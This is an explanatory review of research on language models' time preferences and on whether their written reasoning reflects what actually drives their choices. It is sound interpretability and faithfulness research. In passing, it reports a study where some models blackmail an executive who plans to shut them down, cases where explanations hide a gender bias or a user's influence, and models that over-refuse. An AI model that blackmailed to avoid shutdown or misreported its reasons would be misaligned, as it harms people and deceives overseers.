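The order of the fields matters more for another of the study's conclusions. When Bini and colleagues told the models to think like rational investors, the share of rational answers to the six questions about preferences rose by about 4 percentage points. Almost all of the increase disappeared once they accounted for the model's stated confidence and its description of its reasoning as analytical. They conclude that the instruction worked through these two things, but the model wrote both after its choice. A model that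 has just picked the option favoured by a calculation will naturally call its reasoning analytical, whatever led it to that option. The label might still reflect something about how the model reached its answer, but the statistics can't establish that it does.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* tested twelve models with a list of eight questions. Each question offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week, which fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 in the last. The models had to reply with only the number of the question at which they would start choosing the later payment. The researchers then asked for reasons in a separate message.

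The answers show how easily a model can justify a number it has already given. A DeepSeek model explained that it had chosen question 7 because 14 cents was now small enough to make waiting worthwhile. It had answered 5 on another occasion, and when the researchers asked about the change, it replied that it had no stable internal state and that both numbers fell within a plausible human range. Gemini defended question 6 as a "personal valuation" of a 33% return, then described the same answer as an example constructed to illustrate an economic principle. Grok supported question 2 with a discounting formula that put two weeks between the payments, when the real gap was three. It seems unlikely that Grok had used this formula to reach its answer. These are single conversations, so they don't show how often models do this.

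One prompt in the same study told the models to think step by step without showing the steps and to return only a number. A model without hidden reasoning has nowhere to write such steps, so any change in its answers would come from the instruction itself, one possible explanation for GPT-4's greater patience when it reasoned. The prompt would be useful for judging chain-of-thought prompting, but the study's discussion concentrates on its other prompts.

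### A deadline that only one option could meet

Both kinds of survey assume that a choice reflects how the model weighs money against time. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* tests this assumption on 30 models. The models chose between an investment that returned $20,000 in six months and one that returned $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Without a deadline, the longer investment is attractive to anyone reasonably patient, since even $100,000 works out to a gain of about 18% a year over the extra wait. But some of the 960 prompts also set a deadline for the results. If it was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so the size of the other reward was irrelevant.

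Qwen3-4B chose the investment that couldn't pay out in time in 47% to 53% of these cases. The researchers found that its choices followed the order in which the prompt listed the options, rather than reflecting indecision. The size of the reward made almost no difference.

If the order of the options is balanced and a model chooses only by that order, the totals alone make it look close to its indifference point at every delay and amount. Goli and Singh's formula would still return a discount rate for such a model, but that rate wouldn't describe how the model values time.

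When the prompt gave no deadline, Qwen3-4B made the same choice after the researchers swapped the options. Its choice depended on their order only when a deadline conflicted with the larger reward, so checking for order effects on just the easiest version of a question is not enough.

Among the other models, only the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 made the right choice, the investment that could meet the deadline, 95% to 100% of the time. This is encouraging for surveys of leading models and fits the high competence scores in the patience test. But the smaller Claude models reached this level with a simple two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines. A rule such as "if there is a deadline, take the sooner reward" would give the right answer for any deadline under ten years and could go wrong after that. Even a perfect score on questions with a right answer can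 come from a shortcut, which is a reason to vary the deadline widely.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Published choices by language models imply yearly discount rates from under 4% to well over 1,000%. Much of this range comes from the questions. The table converts the offers in three studies to ordinary yearly returns:

| Study | Whose choice | Reward | Extra wait | Yearly return on offer | Implied yearly discount rate |
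|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | The model's, as a survey participant | 1,000 tokens or more | 1 month to 3 years | 5% to 200% | About 130% to 210% (GPT-4) |
| Fish and colleagues | A user's | $100 or more | 1 month to 5 years | 1% to 80% | About 4% to 12% (16 models) |
| *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* | The model's, or a persona's | 13 to 20 cents | 3 weeks | 0%, then 143% or more | From under 143% to over 14,000% (single conversations) |

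The last two ranges of returns barely overlap. Waiting three weeks to get 20 cents instead of 19 amounts to a return of 143% a year, though it sounds like a poor deal. A chooser with a discount rate of 100% would therefore look as patient as possible on the list of eight questions, because it would wait whenever waiting paid anything extra. The same chooser would look as impatient as possible on the patience test, where the best of the 240 offers pays only 80% and it would turn them all down. By Goli and Singh's estimates, GPT-4 would also have refused all of them.

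Small sums make this worse because people discount small rewards more steeply than large ones, and hardly anyone would keep track of a payment for three weeks to gain a cent. A model that imitates people might reasonably do the same, and its very high yearly discount rate would then mostly reflect how little a cent is worth.

Whether a model seems patient also depends on the comparison. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, some versions of Gemini and Claude looked patient compared with the human control group, but their k of 0.0016 still cuts the value of a reward a year away by 37%. A chooser with that k would need 58% extra to wait the year, about five times what the least patient models required in the test with $100. The human figures vary just as much. A person with the control group's k of 0.013 would need 475% extra to wait a year, while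 the Danish experiment with real money put the discount rate at 28%. So the spread among language models is partly one that economists had already found in people.

The role a model is given also affects its choices. A model choosing for a user may aim for what a sensible adviser would recommend, while one playing a survey participant may aim for what a typical person would do. In the eight-question study, DeepSeek's reasoning model and Grok-3 Mini became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a national disaster. When told simply to be future-oriented or present-oriented, these two models moved across most of the range the questions could measure, but GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction.

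Two of these surveys tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, so their results can be compared with the model held roughly constant. When it chose for a user and gave reasons, its discount rate for a one-month wait was 12.4%, meaning it would wait for about $101 rather than take $100 now, although its answers were less reliable than any other model's. When it chose for itself and named its choice first, it always took $100 today over $110 tomorrow, so no single discount rate fits both results. The surveys differ in whom the model chose for, the length of the delay, how well known the question is, and where the reasons appear, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference.

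Fish and colleagues see their scores mainly as a way to rank models against each other, and leave open whether the interest rates carry over to other settings. Their 240 offers would be a good basis for testing this, because researchers could keep the offers fixed and change one feature at a time, starting with whether the money goes to the user or the model. They could also turn off the models' thinking and ask only for the choice, which would supply the comparison that the original test lacks.

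## Whether the choice is settled before the reasons are written

Reasoning changed how often GPT-4 and Qwen3-4B chose the later reward, but this doesn't show that they based their choices on the reasons they wrote. A model might settle on an option while processing the question and then write reasons to match. To test this, researchers have altered the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and have tried to predict the answer from the model's internal state before it writes any reasoning. Few of these experiments involve delayed rewards, so much of the evidence comes from other choices and judgements.

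### A sum over reasoning texts

Over many runs on the same offer, a model's chance of choosing the later option is again a sum over the texts it might write:

P(later) = Σ P(text) × P(later | text)

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Kind of text | P(text) | P(later given the text) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the yearly return | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Dwells on urgent needs | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
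| Does some of each | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.35, so the model chooses the later reward 35% of the time. If a new prompt led it to calculate the return in half of its texts and focus on urgent needs in only 30%, the total would rise to 49%, as long as the third column stayed the same.

But the total would also be 35% if the model had a 35% chance of waiting after every kind of text, and then a different mix of texts wouldn't change the total. Comparing texts and choices across many offers doesn't show whether the text affects the choice either, because a high interest rate could lead the model both to calculate the return and to wait. To find out, researchers have to change the text while keeping the question the same.

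The text could affect the choice by doing the weighing. The model would work out the return or assess the risk in writing, and its choice would depend on the result. Alternatively, the vocabulary could prime an option, so that words like "urgent" make the sooner option more likely even in a sentence that denies any urgency. Or the text could merely justify a choice that was already fixed. These accounts make different predictions:

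| Change to the text | Text does the weighing | Vocabulary primes an option | Text justifies a fixed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Choice may change if a deciding step is lost | Choice shifts as loaded words are lost | No change |
| Edit "I need the tokens soon" to "I do not need the tokens soon" | Model waits more often | Little change | No change |
| Replace it with filler | Choice is close to the one without reasons | Choice is close to the one without reasons | No change |
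| Swap in a text from another run | Choice follows the new argument | Choice follows the new vocabulary | No change |

The accounts can be combined, and different ones may fit the same model on different offers. Qwen3-4B sometimes wrote an argument for taking the money today and then chose to wait, so its choice can't always have followed from its argument.

The choice also can't be settled in advance on every offer. Before a model writes its first word, its internal state depends only on the prompt, so it is essentially the same in every run. If the model waits in some runs and not in others, the random selection of words must be responsible, so the choice was still open when the writing started. It may be settled soon afterward, because once a model has written "I would prefer the 1,000 tokens", the reasons that follow may have little effect on the choice.

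### Cutting, editing and replacing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran several of these tests on a conversational model with 175 billion parameters. For each question in eight multiple-choice sets, they collected 100 reasoning texts of about four sentences. They then cut each text off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer each time. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

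The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let it continue. In one problem, the model had correctly calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, it calculated 6% and picked a different answer, so here the answer clearly depended on the written reasoning. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is some evidence against priming by particular words, at least on questions with a correct answer. Filler text didn't improve accuracy.

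How much the model's answers depended on its reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on it more than in any other set except algebra. Reasoning could similarly change choices about delayed rewards without improving them.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may be able to reach it from the question alone or from its reasoning, so removing the reasoning doesn't show which one it used when it had both.

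In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question, including whether a behaviour was socially acceptable. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed.

They then swapped in reasoning that contained a mistake implying the opposite answer. The models changed their answers more often, and when the task was to spot anachronisms, every model did so more than half the time. Reasoning helped accuracy least on that task, so the models evidently didn't need it to answer, yet they followed it when it was misleading. A model can therefore have an answer ready before it reasons and still change that answer in response to the written reasoning.

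Text that a researcher pastes into a model's reasoning may also have less influence than text the model would have written itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences into the reasoning that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves, or took from other models or other runs, made almost no difference on average. When they instead had the model generate many possible next sentences and picked ones with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some of these sentences eliminated blackmail entirely.

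Swap tests, which replace a model's reasoning with other text, can't always show whether the model had already made its choice. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes one in which the same passage replaces a model's reasoning before every navigation decision. The passage comes from the model's own output and concludes that it should turn right. If the model still turned left, it might have settled on left before reasoning, or it might have disregarded the passage because it didn't match the scene. The same ambiguity would arise if a researcher inserted a paragraph about urgent needs before every choice between rewards.

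### Letting the model rewrite its reasons

Macar and colleagues prefer to use resampling. They keep the reasoning up to a given sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and record how often it reaches each decision. Comparing the results from continuing just before and just after a sentence shows how much that sentence changed the probability of the decision.

They used this method on Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They chose eight prompts on which its answers varied, and it answered "yes" 46% of the time on average. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified made a rejection more likely. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

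The researchers also compared identical résumés under names typical of Black women and of white men. On average, the sentences in the reasoning statistically accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions, though the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. This part of the analysis was correlational, but it suggests that the name affected the decision largely through the written reasoning.

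A further experiment gives stronger evidence for this kind of influence. A DeepSeek model answered exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a reasoning text that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added this text, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint, and the model became steadily more likely to give the hinted answer. Since the hint was absent, the text must have caused the increase. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" because the hint biased many small steps instead of fixing the answer at the start.

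A reason can be prominent in a model's chain of thought and still have little effect on its decision. In the blackmail scenario, models wrote sentences about their own survival, which look like an obvious motive. Removing these sentences and keeping similar ones from reappearing hardly changed the decisions. Sentences that planned what to do affected them more. The same procedure could show whether sentences about urgent needs affect choices between sooner and later rewards. It would work best on offers near the indifference point, where the model's choice varies from run to run.

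### Predicting the answer before the reasons

As a language model processes each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model will answer yes or no. If the probe succeeds using activations from before the model has written any reasons, those activations already contained information about the answer. Probes are often scored by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

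Cox and colleagues trained probes on activations from just before the reasoning began. The probes scored 0.993 to 0.998 on social acceptability but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also generally improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models seem to have worked out more of those answers while writing.

Choices about rewards might look like either. A probe would probably do well on Goli and Singh's offers, since GPT-4 was more likely to choose the later reward when the interest rate was higher, and the rate is in the question. That wouldn't show that the choice was already settled. A fair test would compare the probe with a prediction based on the wording of the question alone.

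*Why2Speak* (2026) includes such a comparison for a model deciding whether to intervene. With reasoning switched off, a probe of the model's activations on the prompt predicted the decision with a score of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the text. With reasoning on, activations at the same position predicted the decision little better than the text did, and the score rose to 0.976 only by the end of the reasoning. The model apparently decided earlier when it had to answer immediately than when it could reason first.

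Other reasoning models seem to lean towards a decision sooner. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two models would use a software tool to answer requests from two benchmarks. Probes predicted this before the first word of reasoning, with scores above 0.9 in every case. These early predictions matched those at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning could still change some decisions.

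The researchers then tried steering, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations to influence what it does. They used the average difference between the activations before the model decided to use a tool and those before it decided not to. At the highest strengths, steering reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering with numbers taken from an unrelated task reversed none.

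The models often wrote reasons for the decision that steering pushed them towards. When Qwen3-4B was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, it originally wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the user might want the song, then set the volume to 100. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so steering may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the decision, even though such reasons look like after-the-fact explanations. This would help explain why steering towards tool use on one benchmark reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with thinking on and only 29% with it off.

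Tak and colleagues tried to separate these routes by steering models towards emotions such as fear. In several tasks, steering only the reasoning had broadly the same effect as steering everything the model wrote. They conclude that much of the influence on choices came through the reasoning.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reaches a more negative conclusion about four reasoning models deciding whether to comply with requests. It describes their thinking as largely after-the-fact rationalisation, partly because turning it on didn't consistently improve their decisions. With thinking on, three models tended to comply too readily and the fourth tended to refuse too much. But if thinking shifted the balance between complying and refusing, it affected some decisions. Researchers studying delayed rewards are trying to explain this kind of shift, whether or not it is an improvement.

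### Inside a model choosing between dated rewards

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* applies probing, steering and patching to choices over time. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B without a thinking mode.

The researchers first trained probes to distinguish short-term answers, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting", from long-term ones, such as "Culture-building and capability development". Accuracy peaked at 99.2% in layer 26 of 36 and fell to about 50% when they shuffled the labels. This shows that the network represents the difference between short-term and long-term answers, but it doesn't show which the model prefers, because the labels described the answers rather than the model's choices.

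They looked for the preference itself using questions about investments, most of which set a deadline. Four tokens separate the user's question from the model's response: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant". The researchers plotted the activations at each token. At the first, cases in which the model went on to choose the sooner option overlapped heavily with those in which it chose the later one. By the fourth, the two groups were clearly separate, before the model had written any of its answer. This evidence is based on visual inspection of the plots, which the researchers call descriptive.

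Patching tests whether activations affect the choice by copying them from one run into another and checking whether the choice changes. In one example, the model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years. It chose the $20,000 when the prompt set an eight-month deadline and the $500,000 when there was no deadline. The researchers copied activations from the run with the deadline into the run without it, one layer at a time. At layer 20, this had little effect, but by layer 24 it switched the choice to the $20,000. Across 71 pairs of prompts, the most influential component was also in layer 24. It was an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens.

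Steering could then shift the preference in either direction. On 20 new prompts, the average probability per token was about 1.2 times as high for the long-term answer as for the short-term one before steering. Steering towards the long term at layer 22 raised this ratio about 3.4-fold, to about 4. The ratio does not measure how often the model chose each answer. The prompts concerned general priorities, not sums of money, and stronger steering made the model's writing worse.

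These results don't show that reasoning has no effect on the choice in a model that reasons first. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had no reasoning phase, and the format for the investment questions put "I choose" before "My reasoning". The model had to have a choice ready when it began to answer, so its reasons could only explain that choice after the fact. The *Why2Speak* result suggests that activations at the same point could be quite different if the model were about to reason.

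Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested steering on choices about money in the larger Qwen3-32B, also with thinking off. They derived the direction from short-term and long-term answers to general questions, then asked for advice on taking one sum now or another after a delay of an hour to ten years. The table gives the average indifference point across the delays, for $100 now:

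| Steering at layer 40 | Later reward needed to match $100 now | Share of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | $834 | 36.3% |
| None | $267 | 54.7% |
| Towards the long term | $112 | 80.4% |

Pushing the model's activations in random directions with the same strength had smaller effects, with no consistent pattern. But the chosen direction may represent more than time preference, since the long-term answers also tended to be more abstract and less urgent. The strongest pushes were also large compared with the model's normal activations.

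A version of the experiment with reasoning could test whether the choice is settled early. Researchers could steer the model only while it processes the question, then let it reason. If the model always still made the choice it makes without steering, the early preference would matter little. If steering changed the choice, they could replace the model's reasoning with reasoning from unsteered runs to see whether the effect depended on the written text.

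### How aversion to risk affects patience

Steering can also reveal connections between preferences. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen (2025) found a direction in models' activations that ordered their choices between lotteries from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Steering the models towards risk seeking made their choices more patient, lowering their implied discount rates, and steering them towards risk aversion did the opposite. Leng and Nguyen note that the correlation is reversed in people, with more risk-averse people tending to be more patient. Steering along this direction had only a weak effect on how much money the models kept when dividing it with someone else.

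One explanation is that uncertainty influences the models' choices between rewards. If a model treats a later payment as less certain, making the model more averse to risk should make it less willing to wait. This would fit with how often GPT-4 mentions risk in its reasons.

But risk aversion can raise the implied discount rate even when payment is certain, because extra money is worth less to a risk-averse chooser, as the Danish researchers explained. If the value of a reward grows with its square root, 1,562 tokens are worth only 1.25 times as much as 1,000, and waiting 24 months for them is like earning about 12% a year instead of 25%. Someone with a discount rate of 15% would turn the offer down and appear to have a rate above 25%.

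Guaranteeing the later payment would help separate the two explanations. If doubt about payment is responsible, a guarantee that the model accepts should weaken the effect of steering on patience, whereas the effect should remain if the falling value of extra money is responsible. Either way, the model's attitude to risk could influence its choice without appearing in its written reasons.

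## Whether models name the attributes that drive their choices

Steering can reveal an influence that a model's stated reasons omit, but it requires access to the model's activations. A simpler test, which works on any model, is to change one attribute of the options and ask the model to choose again. Unlike tests that edit the reasoning text, this one lets the model produce its own reasoning.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made an early case for such tests in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They took ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence that could support either answer, such as what each person was doing or saying. Models sometimes gave socially biased answers and justified them with this evidence, so the bias did not appear in their explanations.

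In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example inspired by that work. They asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. It preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender. They often cited age, skills and personality, which can't explain the reversal because they hadn't changed.

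Matton and colleagues scored models' faithfulness across whole sets of questions. They measured how much changing each feature of a question altered a model's answers and how often its explanations presented that feature as an influence, then correlated the two. On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The ranking is uncertain with so few questions, but the more advanced models did not appear more faithful. In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer most, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

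### Working out the weights from choices

When options differ in several ways at once, researchers can estimate how much each attribute matters by fitting a formula to many choices. A common one is

P(A) = σ(β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …)

Each d is the difference between options A and B on one attribute, and each β is the weight of that attribute. β₀ captures any tendency to pick the option labeled A. As before, σ turns the total into a probability.

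Suppose a model chooses between payments that differ in size and in the reliability of the payer, both of which can be low (−1), medium (0) or high (1). When A is one level better on size and the options are otherwise equal, the model chooses A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 1. When A is one level better on reliability alone, the model chooses it 82% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 1.5. Now let A be a large payment from an unreliable payer, and B a small payment from a payer of medium reliability:

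| Attribute | Weight | Difference (A − B) | Contribution to choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.0 | +2 | +2.0 |
| Reliability | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

The contributions add up to 0.5, so the model chooses A 62% of the time. When it does, size drives the choice, because reliability counts against A. Making the sizes equal would cut the chance of choosing A to 18%, while making the payers equally reliable would raise it to 88%.

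If the model chose A and named reliability as the most important attribute, it would be wrong about this choice but right about its weights, since each level of reliability counts for more. A question about "the most important attribute" could refer to either the choice or the weights, which is a reason to ask specifically about the choice at hand.

### Four attributes and one stated reason

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) applied this method to four models, each with thinking on and off. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, which differed on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence, and the goal was the best patient outcome over five years. In every pair, each option was better than the other on at least one attribute.

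The models answered with a letter and then the single attribute they said mattered most, as in "A. Safety." So when thinking was off, the stated reason came after the choice. Freedman and Toni fitted the weights for each model and subject on 400 problems and tested them on 100 others. They showed every problem in four versions, varying the order of the attributes and swapping the labels, and asked each version three times.

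The fitted formula predicted 80.4% of the choices on the new problems, compared with 69.2% for adding up the levels with equal weights. The model named the attribute the formula identified as the driver only 61.0% of the time. The table averages the results over the three subjects, and its last column divides the second result by the first.

| Model | Thinking | Choices predicted | Named attribute matched driver | Match rate among predicted choices (at most) |
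|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Off | 87.5% | 69.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | On | 85.5% | 78.2% | 91% |
| GPT-5-nano | Off | 82.6% | 47.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5-nano | On | 80.2% | 63.5% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 83.4% | 60.3% | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 81.5% | 69.0% | 85% |
| Ministral-3-14B | Off | 77.1% | 56.3% | 73% |
| Ministral-3-14B | On | 65.3% | 43.6% | 67% |

Three of the four models named the deciding attribute more accurately with thinking on, and this held for drugs, policies and software. Perhaps these models compared the attributes while thinking and then took the deciding one from their own text. Ministral is the exception, but its two rows come from separately trained versions of the model, so they don't isolate the effect of thinking. For the two GPT-5 models, "off" means minimal reasoning effort.

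The gap between 80.4% and 61.0% overstates how often the models misreported their reasons. Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that most favoured the option the formula predicted. A model that chose the other option would normally name an attribute that favoured its choice, which couldn't match the driver. Nearly all the matches must therefore come from the 80.4% of choices that the formula predicted correctly, and the match rate among those could be as high as 76%.

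However, a model could often match by luck, even with four possible answers. It could pick at random from the attributes on which its chosen option was ahead, and often there is only one. If the three levels were equally common, such guesses would match 59% of the time for a model that always chose the option ahead on more attributes, and 77% of the time for a model whose choices did not depend on that number. By this standard, GPT-5-nano's 58% without thinking is no better than guessing, while GPT-5-mini's 91% with thinking is clearly better.

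However, the models did not name attributes arbitrarily. In two further versions of the drug problems, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, and the formula identified it as the driver of the choice in at most 1.6%.

### Can the formula be trusted?

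The formula is only an approximation, so a mismatch could mean the formula is wrong and the model's stated reasons are right. Freedman and Toni call the formula a reconstruction and don't treat it as the truth about how the model decides.

They tried two more flexible formulas. One allowed a two-level difference to count for more or less than twice a one-level difference, and the other allowed the attributes to interact. The match rate stayed between 60% and 61%, and the new formulas identified the same driver as the original in 96% and 93% of cases. There also wasn't much left for a better formula to explain, because two answers to the same problem, across its versions and repeats, agreed only 73% of the time. By a rough calculation, no formula based only on the attributes could have predicted more than about 84% of the choices.

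A more direct check is to remove the attribute. In three combinations of model and subject, Freedman and Toni found 314 cases where the model named one attribute and the formula pointed to another, and tested both:

| Change to the problem | Choice changed after altering the formula's driver | Choice changed after altering the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
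| Set both options to medium | 59.6% | 30.6% |

When a model's report and the formula disagreed, the formula usually predicted better what would change the choice. The figures in the last column may also overstate the accuracy of the models' reports, because some choices would have changed anyway on a second try.

Close trade-offs are a more serious problem. If safety contributes 1.0 to a choice and efficacy 0.9, naming efficacy is hardly an error. Freedman and Toni ranked the choices by the gap between the largest and second-largest contributions. In the quarter with the smallest gaps, the models named an attribute other than the largest contributor 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter with the largest gaps. But the quarter with the largest gaps probably includes many problems where only one attribute favoured the chosen option, which makes the right answer obvious.

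A choice can also have several sufficient reasons. If a drug is both safer and more effective, removing either advantage might leave the choice unchanged. Neither would then count as a driver when attributes are changed one at a time, though it would be odd to say that neither mattered. Asking for the weight of every attribute avoids having to choose a single driver. Freedman and Toni tried something similar by asking each model, in a new conversation, to score from 0 to 1 how decisive each difference was. The highest-scoring attribute matched the formula's driver 61.3% of the time, almost the same as before.

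### Hotels and the reasons for recommending them

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, ran the study closest in form to Goli and Singh's conjoint. Twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, each made over 3,000 recommendations, each time choosing one of five invented hotels and giving a reason of one or two sentences. The researchers randomly varied seven hotel attributes and the order of the hotels. Raising a hotel's guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased its chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and raising its price from $129 to $249 reduced that chance by 30.0 points.

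For each model, Baig and colleagues ranked the attributes by their effect and by how often they appeared in the model's reasons. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. A hotel's place in the list almost never appeared in the reasons, although it affected the models' choices more than whether the hotel belonged to a chain. Chains appeared in 55% of one model's reasons, but across all the models chain membership accounted for only 2% of the attributes' total effect.

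The models normally gave the choice first. When Baig and colleagues asked for the reason first, none of the estimated effects changed by more than 0.8 percentage points. By contrast, GPT-4's choices between rewards changed considerably when it reasoned first. But a sentence or two about hotels leaves little room for reasoning. Both versions also asked for a reason, so the study doesn't show how the models would have chosen if they hadn't been asked for one.

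These correlations describe a model's reasons as a whole. A model could do fairly well by using the fact that travellers generally care about ratings and prices, without any information about its own choices.

### Weights that a model cannot guess

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models arbitrary preferences that common sense could not predict. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and assigned each one five random weights between −100 and 100. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each chooser. The training examples included the options and the choices but not the weights.

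Researchers fitted a formula to each model's new choices to find the weights it had actually learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model to consider a choice and report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without saying which option it would choose. The model therefore couldn't infer the weights from its earlier decisions.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
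|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked about the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences had not been instilled, so the models had only their own assumptions about them. The training raised the correlation for these characters from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation they know of in people is about 0.80.

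A correlation of 0.5 is well above zero, but it means the reported weights account for only about a quarter of the variation in the actual ones. The models were also asked directly for weights on five listed attributes. A model that can answer such a request may still not mention the same attributes when it explains a choice in its own words.

The ability may also depend on the size of the model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models. All sizes learned the choices well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to give accurate reports. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reported weights were negatively correlated with the actual ones. Models of these two sizes also gave contradictory results for delayed rewards, so there is reason to be wary of their reports about their own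 priorities.

In a second training run, the largest model learned to choose according to the intended weights before it could report accurately. At one point, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, while its reports correlated with its choices at 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues found that the preferences had moved to earlier layers of the network by then. In models that reported accurately, choosing and reporting also relied on more similar parts of the network.

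A model can report its preferences accurately without observing its own decision as it makes it. Training on Macbeth's choices might also have taught the model a fact about Macbeth, which it then repeats when asked. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such evidence doesn't establish that a model monitors its own internal states. The objection matters less for stated reasons about rewards, because a researcher who wants to know whether a guarantee would change a model's choice needs an accurate report, however the model arrives at it. The objection becomes important when an attribute affects a choice on only one occasion, since stored knowledge about general preferences would not include it.

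### Suggestions that change the answer

A user's suggestion is one such driver. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave models factual questions with remarks such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The models had to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information it depended on. The researchers also asked each question four times without the remark. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the remark, but at most once in the four attempts without it. They counted the suggestion as not influential if the model rejected it, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without the remark.

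Eleven leading models answered 1,708 questions. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

The other six credited influential suggestions between 8% and 31% of the time, so they usually left the influence out. GPT-5 mini credited them 71% of the time, but it credited the user almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference. If a model mentions an attribute every time, we can't use those mentions to tell when the attribute matters. The same would apply to a model that mentioned uncertainty in every choice about rewards.

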